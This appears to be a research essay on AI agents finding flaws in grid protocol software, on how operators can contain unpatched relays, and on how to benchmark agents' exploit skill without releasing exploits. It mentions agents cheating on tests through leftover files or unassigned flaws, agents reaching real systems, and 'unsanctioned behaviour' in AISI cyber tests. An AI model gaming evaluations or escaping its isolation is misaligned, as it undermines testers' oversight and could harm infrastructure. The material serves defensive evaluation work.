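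Some devices will never get an update. During its search of ten TCP/IP stacks, Forescout examined firmware from a discontinued wireless access point whose manufacturer had gone out of business. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* reports that the AI system also found seven flaws specific to that device, including an administrator password the owner couldn't change and a buffer overflow in the function that installs new firmware.

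Access points differ from relays, and Forescout gives no count of grid devices without a vendor. But utilities often keep relays for 15 years or more, so some will outlast their manufacturers or the period of promised support. Barry Mainz, Forescout's chief executive, argues that organisations should prioritise containing the risk over patching. Forescout sells products for containment, but when a device has no vendor, the only alternative is to replace it.

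### Whether AI favours defenders or attackers

Defenders can run the same AI search as attackers, and a maintainer who searches a library before each release can remove flaws that no attacker has seen. How much this helps depends on whether the maintainer's search finds the same flaws an attacker's would.

Suppose a library contains ten flaws and the maintainer's search finds 40 per cent of them, roughly the share of known flaws that Forescout's system rediscovered. The maintainer fixes those four, leaving six. If an attacker's search can find only the same four, the attacker finds no unpatched flaws. If the two searches are independent, the attacker finds 40 per cent of the remaining six, or 2.4 flaws on average.

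The libIEC61850 advisories suggest that one search isn't enough to find every flaw. Agarwal reported four, and CISA published eight others a week after his. Maintainers would therefore benefit from repeating the search with different models and methods, which costs little compared with a conventional review.

A corrected library protects only the devices that contain it, so an attacker can keep using an old flaw for as long as old firmware remains in service. Agarwal notes that Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that state-linked attackers were asking AI models to search device firmware and protocol software for flaws that allow code execution without a password.

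One unpatched device is enough for an attacker who is looking for a way into a network, or who is attacking a substation that is an area's only supply. Elsewhere on the grid, losing one relay often causes no outage. If a utility has updated 380 of its 400 relays, the remaining 20 may not be enough to cause a large blackout, so a partial update already reduces the danger. For the next few years, AI will probably help defenders most with new software and attackers most with equipment that utilities are slow to update.

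### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a coalition of 12 large technology companies, on 7 April 2026. Its members use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix serious flaws before attackers find them. POWER reports that by the launch the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

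These results matter to utilities because control centres run ordinary operating systems. However, none of POWER's examples involves a relay or a grid protocol library, and the partners it names are cloud, networking, software and security companies. At the launch, Anthropic promised to publish lessons and practical recommendations within 90 days, by early July. The coalition also planned guidance on disclosure, automated patching and regulated industries. Maintainers of open source software for energy systems could apply for access to Anthropic's models, which could help a small company such as MZ Automation.

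POWER predicts that AI-written patches will dramatically shorten repairs in the power sector. The Linux Foundation says that models such as Mythos Preview already produce usable patches, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who was sceptical at first, has accepted that some are good. But in the libIEC61850 case, writing the patches took one day out of 77, so an instant patch would have saved operators only a day, and the manufacturer's and the utility's own tests would still have followed. AI would save more time if it helped manufacturers identify affected products and test new firmware against other companies' equipment.

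### What operators can do without a patch

An operator first has to know which devices contain the library. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can show this if the manufacturer supplies one and keeps it accurate. Agarwal recommends that buyers use their contracts to assign this work to suppliers, who have the source code. Suppliers would have to disclose the components they use, follow security fixes to those components, and state for each product whether a new advisory applies.

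Searching for the library without the manufacturer's help is less reliable. Security Arsenal, which sells security monitoring, offers a script that looks for libIEC61850 files on Linux computers. It can find the library on a gateway or server that stores it as a separate file. Owners can't run such a script on many relays. If a manufacturer has compiled the library into a larger program, the script finds no separate file and wrongly reports that the library is absent.

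Segmentation, the division of a network into zones, reduces the number of computers that can send a malicious message. If a relay needs MMS requests only from one gateway and one engineering computer, a firewall can block MMS from everything else. An attacker must first take over one of those two machines. The advice to segment networks applies to almost any protocol flaw, and CISA's *ICSA-26-036-03* (2026) gives it for open62541, another open source protocol library.

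GOOSE messages don't pass through an ordinary firewall between zones, so the operator has to configure the network switches to let only the intended devices send and receive them. Agarwal advises rejecting untrusted GOOSE traffic at the network's edge where operations allow it. Neither measure stops an attacker who controls a trusted device. For example, firewall rules that allowed traffic from the shared gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory would have let its commands through.

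Operators can also switch off services they don't use. The heap overflow in libIEC61850 is in the MMS file service, which transfers files to and from a device. With that service off, an attacker can't reach the overflow. This is less convenient for engineers, who often use file transfer to collect a relay's recordings of a fault, but they could switch the service on only when they need it, if the manufacturer provides a setting. The flaws in reading and writing values are harder to avoid, because normal operation depends on those functions.

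Monitoring can't prevent a crash when one malformed message is enough to cause it. But it can show the operator that a relay restarted just as an unusual message arrived, which may be in time to protect the next relay. Security Arsenal suggests watching for device restarts and surges in GOOSE traffic. Its GOOSE rule flags every GOOSE message, including those a substation sends constantly in normal operation, so a utility would have to narrow it to unexpected senders.

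POWER also warns against separate monitoring systems for offices, substations and cloud services. It cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 75 per cent of breaches had left signs in logs that nobody acted on in time. The company sells combined monitoring, but the warning fits what happened at the second Polish heating plant, where staff at first blamed the shutdown on contractors.

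Finally, Agarwal recommends assigning each unpatched flaw to a named person, with a deadline for deciding what to do about it. A company that builds its own software can fix the old version, contain the risk, replace the product or accept the danger. The buyer of a relay can usually only contain the risk and press the supplier for a fix, and without a deadline can end up waiting for years.

### Legal deadlines

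Few legal deadlines cover the slowest steps. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, including products already on the market. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty wouldn't have sped up the libIEC61850 release, because CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaws.

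The North American reliability standard CIP-007 requires utilities to check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to their more important control systems. They then have 35 days to install each patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk. These deadlines apply only after a patch is released, and a patch for a relay is usually a firmware update from the manufacturer. A utility can therefore follow the rule while a flaw in a shared library stays unpatched for years.

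### Memory-safe rewrites

Rewriting a library in a memory-safe language such as Rust would remove most of these flaws. If the invented parser were written in Rust, a bounds check would stop the copy from writing past the end of the 16-byte buffer. Step Function I/O already sells a DNP3 library written in Rust that programs in C and other languages can use.

Rewriting the software in Rust doesn't prevent every failure. When a Rust program detects an invalid memory access, it normally stops unless the programmer has handled the error, so a badly written parser could still crash a relay. An attacker could no longer run their own code but might still be able to cause a denial of service. A device would also still accept valid commands from anyone if its protocol lacked authentication.

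New code also has to follow every quirk of MMS and its old network layers. AI can help translate the code and compare how the old and new versions reply to the same messages. Like any other update, the new library would then have to pass the manufacturer's and utility's tests and wait for planned outages, and relays that no longer get firmware updates would never receive it.

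## Measuring the capability without publishing exploits

Relays can run old firmware for years, so publishing an exploit to prove what an AI agent can do also helps anyone who wants to attack those relays. Researchers can instead test agents on flaws that maintainers have already fixed, check the results with a program, and publish success rates, conditions and costs while keeping the exploits private. AISI reported its Zero Energy results in roughly this way in December 2026. No published benchmark scores agents on memory-safety flaws in a grid protocol library, but the same methods would work there.

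### Which flaws to use

Patched flaws are the safest material for a test. The maintainer has confirmed that each one is real, the fixed version is available for comparison, and a published success rate gives attackers no new information about the flaw. Testers must also be able to reproduce each flaw, which limits how many are usable. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) collected 403 candidate browser flaws and kept the 185 it could validate. This selection may favour flaws that are easy to trigger.

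Flaws known only to the finder and the software's maintainer make a fairer test than patched ones, which an agent may have learned about in training. Privately reported flaws don't stay private for long, though. The fixes for four flaws in the protocol library libIEC61850 appeared in public code the day after the report, and an agent with internet access could have looked them up from then on. Testers also shouldn't delay reporting a flaw to the maintainer just to keep it usable as a test.

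A third option is to plant new flaws in a copy of the library. No model can have memorised them, but they may be simpler than real flaws, as those in APIOT's deliberately vulnerable firmware probably were. Planted flaws are most useful for checking that the test works.

A test on libIEC61850 could use the 12 flaws in the July 2026 advisories, as long as the model's training data ended before May 2026. The flaws that Claroty found in 2022 would be a poorer choice because Claroty has described one of them in detail.

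### Isolated copies and fixed budgets

The agent should attack a copy of the software that the tester can destroy and rebuild. In ExploitGym, each target runs in its own container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs, and the agent can ask for a clean copy after a crash. Miao and colleagues blocked all outbound traffic from their agents' network except requests to the AI models. Agents under test reached real systems in 2026, and AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber tests, so testers have to verify that the isolation works.

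A tester needs two builds of a protocol library. The first includes a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which lets the tester confirm that a flaw exists. The detector would also stop any exploit at its first invalid access, so the tester measures how far an agent gets on the second build, which omits it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their ordinary C and C++ programs without the detector for the same reason.

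Every attempt also needs the same limit on time, money or tokens, and the limit can determine the result. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours. With a 24-hour limit, it would have succeeded in at most five of the 11, a rate below half. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it.

### An oracle for each level of result

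An oracle has to match the claim it checks. To check a claimed crash, the tester sends the agent's message to both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of the software. If both crash, the agent has found a different problem. ExploitBench uses this comparison for its lower levels.

For grid software, a useful check for denial of service would measure how long the outage lasts. An ordinary client could send the server a valid request every second and record how many go unanswered. A server that restarts in two seconds and one that stays down until someone visits the substation would both count as crashes, but the second is much worse for an operator.

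A test of code execution needs a check that the agent can't pass by using the program's normal functions. ExploitGym hides a secret that those functions can't reach. An AI judge then rejects any attempt that retrieved the secret through a flaw other than the one assigned, which Claude Mythos Preview did 69 times.

Those 69 should count when estimating how dangerous the agent is, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, but not when measuring how many flaws of a certain class lead to code execution.

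An agent may also cheat, for example by finding the answer in a file the tester forgot to remove. Cheng and colleagues describe an automatic scan of ExploitBench's transcripts for signs of cheating. The oracle needs testing too. It should record no successes during a day of ordinary traffic and one success every time a known exploit is run. Zhou and colleagues ran similar checks before PLCBench.

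### Why scores come out too high or too low

A model can score higher on flaws it has memorised without being more skilled. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on newer browser flaws than on ExploitBench's original set. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their smart contract test by choosing 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. A tester can also ask the model to describe a flaw from its CVE number alone, without tools or code. Flaws it can describe belong in a separate group.

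Refusals lower a score and can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a strong model could solve 60 per cent of a benchmark and a weak one 20 per cent, and they refused tasks at those respective rates, regardless of difficulty. The strong model would score about 5 per cent (0.6 × 0.085) and the weak one about 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.41). Those scores would describe the safeguards fairly well, but an attacker who got around them would have a model that could solve 60 per cent of the benchmark.

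Even with safeguards off, a low score may not mean that a model lacks skill. Wang and colleagues arranged for the safeguards to be off in ExploitGym, yet Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task out of the two hours allowed, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. Opus 4.7 may have refused, given up early or wrongly believed that it had finished. A report should count these cases separately, because only the last two are useful evidence about skill.

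A weak harness also makes a model look less capable than it is, as the gains from grid-specific tools in CritBench showed. Testing every model with the same harness makes comparisons fairer, while testing each with its developer's best harness better shows what a skilled attacker could do with it. Testers who have the resources should report both results.

Hints that reveal too much have the opposite effect, as the guided runs in ProtoArena showed. ExploitGym lets the tester separately provide or withhold the description of the flaw, the input that triggers it and the patch. By default it withholds the patch. ExploitBench provides the patch but no triggering input, so scores from the two benchmarks measure attackers who start with different information.

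For a grid library, the hints given to the agent should match what a real attacker would have. Anyone can read the source code and fixes of libIEC61850, so an agent that gets both represents an attacker looking for relays with old firmware. An agent that also gets a message that triggers the flaw represents an attacker after someone has published a proof of concept. An agent with neither the fix nor the message represents someone searching for a new flaw. The three scores should be reported separately, because their average would not correspond to any of these attackers.

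### Comparing agents with people

A success rate doesn't show whether the agent did something hard. To judge that, people have to attempt the same tasks with the same information and time. Security competitions make this comparison easy because many human teams work on the same puzzles under the same time limit, but the organisers design those puzzles to be solvable, whereas a real flaw may not be exploitable.

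Many reports instead estimate how long a task would take a human. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an earlier simulated company network called The Last Ones, which press reports say would take a human about 20 hours. Such estimates give readers a sense of scale, but they are not measurements.

Difficulty ratings can mislead too. On the FrontierCyber benchmark, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, so the labels hardly predicted its results. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges, at 30 per cent, than on the hard ones. Irregular's scale apparently does not fully match what makes a challenge hard for these models.

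To measure uplift, a tester would have to compare people who have an AI agent with similar people who don't. This takes many participants, because a small trial can show a large difference by chance. Suppose ten engineers with an agent and ten without it try to exploit the same flaw, and six succeed in the first group and three in the second. The success rate is twice as high with the agent, but even if the agent made no difference, random assignment would put at least six of the nine successes in the first group about 18% of the time. Grid specialists are scarce, so a convincing trial might need several utilities or universities to pool their staff.

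### What AISI reported about Zero Energy

The Zero Energy network contains three separate groups of Windows systems, for office work, management and research. The models started with no passwords, on an attacker's computer connected to the network. To succeed, they had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a secret tied to the main administrator account. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

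| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI was right to disclose this, because a tester who quietly drops broken runs can improve almost any score. The runs that are easiest to call broken are the ones going badly.

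Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used that time, but the median is a better guide because it was about three times as long. Constantin adds that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and the public version may also behave differently for other reasons.

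The most valuable disclosure is that an error in the router's settings made the test easier. The error let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over one of the company's outward-facing computers. AISI said the models had therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. It plans to correct the error and test starting positions outside and inside the network.

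The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI also described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the models can do from inside a network, since a better harness, a larger budget or help from a person might improve the results. But the results don't establish a minimum for how well the models can break in from outside, because the router error removed part of that task.

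Help Net Security lists the other limits AISI stated. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. This may have helped the models, since the goal was to recover such a secret. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

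These limits affect how widely the result applies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, but two did so the first time AISI used it. Such predictions are worth recording before a test because they show how well experts understand what they are measuring. Here, a team that had tested AI on cyberattacks since 2023 badly underestimated what the models could do.

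### What 12 runs can prove

If an agent's true success rate on a test is *p* and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all 12 of 12 runs is *p*¹². This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78, and smaller when *p* is lower. So 12 successes in 12 runs support a true success rate above about 78 per cent, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence.

An agent that fails all 12 runs probably has a true success rate below about 22 per cent, because the chance of 12 failures, (1 − *p*)¹², is 5 per cent when the success rate *p* is about 0.22. The agent could still succeed one time in six, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

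| Result | What it supports, with one-sided 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | True rate above about 78% |
| 11 successes in 11 runs | True rate above about 76% |
| 11 successes in 12 runs | True rate above about 66% |
| 0 successes in 12 runs | True rate below about 22% |
| 0 successes in 59 runs | True rate below about 5% |
| 0 successes in 299 runs | True rate below about 1% |

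If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure, the lower limit would fall by ten percentage points, as the second and third rows show. The last two rows show how expensive it is to establish that an agent can't do something. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 59 runs would cost about $10,000 and 299 runs about $50,000. Twelve runs cost about $2,000, which is little compared with the five months AISI spent building the network, so there is rarely a good reason to run an existing test only once or twice.

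The calculation assumes that each run is independent, but all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used the same network with the same router error. They are good evidence that the model can solve Zero Energy reliably, but much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general, because AISI has tested only one. Twelve attempts at a single flaw in a grid library would have the same weakness.

ExploitGym gives a model one attempt at each of 898 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, a rate of 17.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 20 per cent. This is a much better estimate of the model's success rate across flaws of that kind than 12 attempts at one flaw could give, but it doesn't show how reliably the model can exploit any particular flaw. A good test therefore needs many flaws and several attempts at each.

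Testers should also decide in advance when to stop. If they keep going until the agent succeeds, their success rate will be too high. AISI has released a tool called optstop that adds runs where a result is still uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on getting a particular answer. A report should print the uncertainty next to the score. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does this for ExploitBench, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

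Cost estimates should also include failed runs, since the attacker pays for those too. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs at $168 each, a success costs an average of $672.

### What to release and what to hold back

A utility deciding whether to spend money on segmentation needs to know how often agents succeed and under what conditions. It doesn't need the exploit. A tester can give it everything in the first column below:

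| Release | Hold back |
|---|---|
| Success rates, with the number of attempts and failures | Messages that trigger a flaw |
| The class of each flaw, such as heap overflow | Exploit code and memory addresses |
| Conditions, such as hardening, product version and hints | Full transcripts of successful attempts |
| Time and model costs | Tools built for one product |
| Hashes of the withheld files | The files themselves |
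| Confirmation from the maintainer or manufacturer | Details of any flaw without a fix |

Transcripts are the hardest material to publish safely. They let outsiders see whether an agent cheated, refused or had help, but the transcript of a successful attempt contains the exploit and usually an explanation of how to build it. Transcripts of failures can be almost as useful to an attacker, because they show which approaches don't work. A tester can instead publish counts of each type of failure and show the transcripts to a trusted reviewer.

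Even a list of conditions can reveal too much when a flaw has no fix. If a tester reports that an unpatched overflow affects one version of a small library, and only when file transfer is on, an attacker knows where to look. The tester should release only totals for such flaws until the maintainer has published a fix.

Confirmation from the maintainer is stronger evidence than the tester's own oracle, because the maintainer knows the code and has little reason to accept a false report. But a maintainer can usually confirm only that the flaw is real, and perhaps that the exploit works on a test server. A relay's manufacturer would have to confirm the effect on the relay.

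### Proving later that a result existed

A tester who withholds an exploit may later have to prove that it existed. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, makes this possible. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash.

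The tester puts everything worth proving into one package and publishes only its hash:

```
package = exploit + run records + test software + name of team + random key
hash    = SHA-256(package)
publish the hash and keep the package secret
```

Months or years later, when most devices have the fix, the tester gives the package to an auditor or to the public. Anyone who has it can recalculate its hash. If that matches the published hash, the package hasn't changed since the hash was published. To cheat, the tester would need two different packages with the same hash. Finding them would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

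The random key prevents guessing. Suppose the tester hashed only a short message, and an attacker knew all but three bytes of it. Those bytes have 2²⁴ possible values, about 17 million, and an ordinary laptop could hash every candidate message within seconds to find the match. A random key of 32 bytes makes this search infeasible, as long as the key and the rest of the package stay secret.

The hash's date has to come from somewhere the tester doesn't control, such as a public mailing list or a timestamping service. A hash on the tester's own website is weak evidence of when it was made, because the tester could have backdated it.

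A matching hash proves only that the package existed by that date. The exploit inside may not work. A person may have written it without AI, or the agent may have needed 500 attempts while the records show only the one that succeeded. The tester may also have published 100 hashes and later opened only the five that turned out well. Testers can partly address this last problem by publishing a hash of the test plan, which lists the flaws and the number of attempts, before the first run, and one hash of the complete record, including failures, afterwards. Once the packages are opened, anyone can check that the record has as many attempts as the plan. Only someone who watched the test, or repeats it, can confirm that the record is accurate.

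### Should researchers publish exploit code?

The best argument for publishing exploit code is that defenders can use it to find which of their devices are affected, as Claroty did by accident with the SIPROTEC 5. A utility could use a published proof of concept to test a spare relay in its own laboratory, then check that the update worked.

Publishing exploit code also lets outsiders check claims about AI. If a security vendor such as Forescout or Frenos reports a success that nobody else can reproduce, readers have to rely on the company's word. Published code can also pressure a manufacturer to fix a flaw that it would otherwise leave unfixed for years.

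Opponents of publishing exploits can point out that a utility can't simply switch off relays in service while they wait for an update. Published code also ends up in the training data of later models. It may teach them to attack similar software, and it means the flaw can no longer be used as a fair test of those models.

The harm from publishing attack code depends on how long attackers would have needed to write it themselves. Suppose a utility needs 700 days to update its relays, and a skilled attacker with an AI agent, starting from the public fix, needs 3 days to write code that crashes a relay and 120 days to write an exploit that runs code on it. Publishing the crash code on the day of the fix gives that attacker 3 extra days to attack, while publishing the full exploit gives 120 extra days to run code on the relays. A novice who could never have written either one gains the full 700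 days whichever is published.

Better agents weaken the arguments both for and against publishing exploits. If an agent can rebuild an exploit from a fix within an hour, a published exploit adds little for an attacker who has such an agent, and a utility that has one can make its own test just as easily. Published code still helps novice attackers and utilities that can't get a capable model. Attackers have an advantage because a single success may be enough, while each utility has to test and repair every affected relay.

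For most grid flaws, the case against publishing a code-execution exploit is stronger than the case for it, because a utility can usually find its affected devices without one. The arguments for and against publishing a crash test are more evenly balanced. After manufacturers have released fixed firmware, they could give the test privately to owners of the equipment, who gain the most from it. When the fixed firmware answers some ordinary request differently from the old version, a check that sends that request is better still, because it identifies the old firmware without crashing anything.

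### Letting someone else check

A trusted third party can verify an exploit without making it public. The tester hands over the exploit and its records, and the third party runs the exploit on its own copy of the target and publishes only whether it worked. This resolves most of the doubts that a hash leaves open.

| Route | Who sees the exploit | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
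| Full publication | Everyone | Anyone with the target can repeat the result | Devices stay exposed until utilities update them |
| Trusted third party | A small team | An independent verdict on whether it works | Outsiders have to trust the team and its security |
| Maintainer's confirmation | The maintainer | The flaw is real | The maintainer may play down its severity |
| Hash alone | Nobody | The file existed by a certain date | It may not work |

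Some existing arrangements resemble this. ExploitBench, for example, checked the transcripts of Anthropic's own runs. Checking transcripts protects against a developer that misreports its scores, but less well against one that quietly repeats a test until it likes the result. Irregular and AISI ran their own tests on GPT-6 Astra, which gives the developer less control.

To repeat a test, outsiders need access to the model as much as to the exploit. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on Kimi K3, because its developer lets people download it. Outsiders can't repeat AISI's Zero Energy runs under the same conditions, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra without its cyber safeguards. Only a handful of approved institutions can independently check the results for the strongest models.

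A third party that verifies grid exploits would need relays from several manufacturers, people who understand power-system protection, and a secure place to keep the files. It would be an attractive target because a thief could steal exploits for many products at once. A government body would also have to convince manufacturers that it won't pass what it learns to its intelligence services. The NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A binding promise to report every flaw to the maintainer within a fixed time would help, as would deleting each exploit after verifying it.

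### A specimen report

The following report, including the library and every number in it, is invented. It contains enough for a utility or another researcher to judge the result without giving details that would help anyone attack a relay.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Demonstration server of an imaginary MMS library, on Linux, in an isolated container |
| Flaws | 12 with fixes: 5 heap overflows, 3 stack overflows and 4 out-of-bounds reads |
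| Memorisation | All 12 became public after the model's training data ended |
| Hints | Source code and fixes, but no triggering messages |
| Limits | Three attempts per flaw, each up to 12 hours or $250 |
| Safeguards and refusals | Safeguards off, and one refusal in 36 attempts, which counts as a failure |
| Faults in the test | The server failed without cause in two attempts, and the team repeated both |
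| Comparison | Two experts with the same information and one week per flaw |
| Proof | Hashes of the plan and the full record, and the maintainer's confirmation of all 11 crashes |

A flaw counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts. The last two rows of the results leave out the four out-of-bounds reads, which can't lead to code execution by themselves.

| Result | Agent | 95% interval | Median model cost of a success | Experts |
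|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the old version but not the fixed one | 11 of 12 | 62–100% | $4 | 12 of 12 |
| Keeps the server offline for over a minute | 9 of 12 | 43–95% | $7 | 11 of 12 |
| Reads or writes memory of its choice | 4 of 12 | 10–65% | $90 | 6 of 12 |
| Code execution, hardening off | 2 of 8 | 3–65% | $160 | 4 of 8 |
| Code execution, hardening on | 0 of 8 | 0–37% | – | 1 of 8 |

The zero in the last row does not prove that hardening stops the agent, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent would still fail on all eight flaws about one time in six. An attacker with five similar flaws and the same success rate would have a 67 per cent chance of exploiting at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The imaginary utility should keep the hardening, but it should test many more flaws before relying on that protection.
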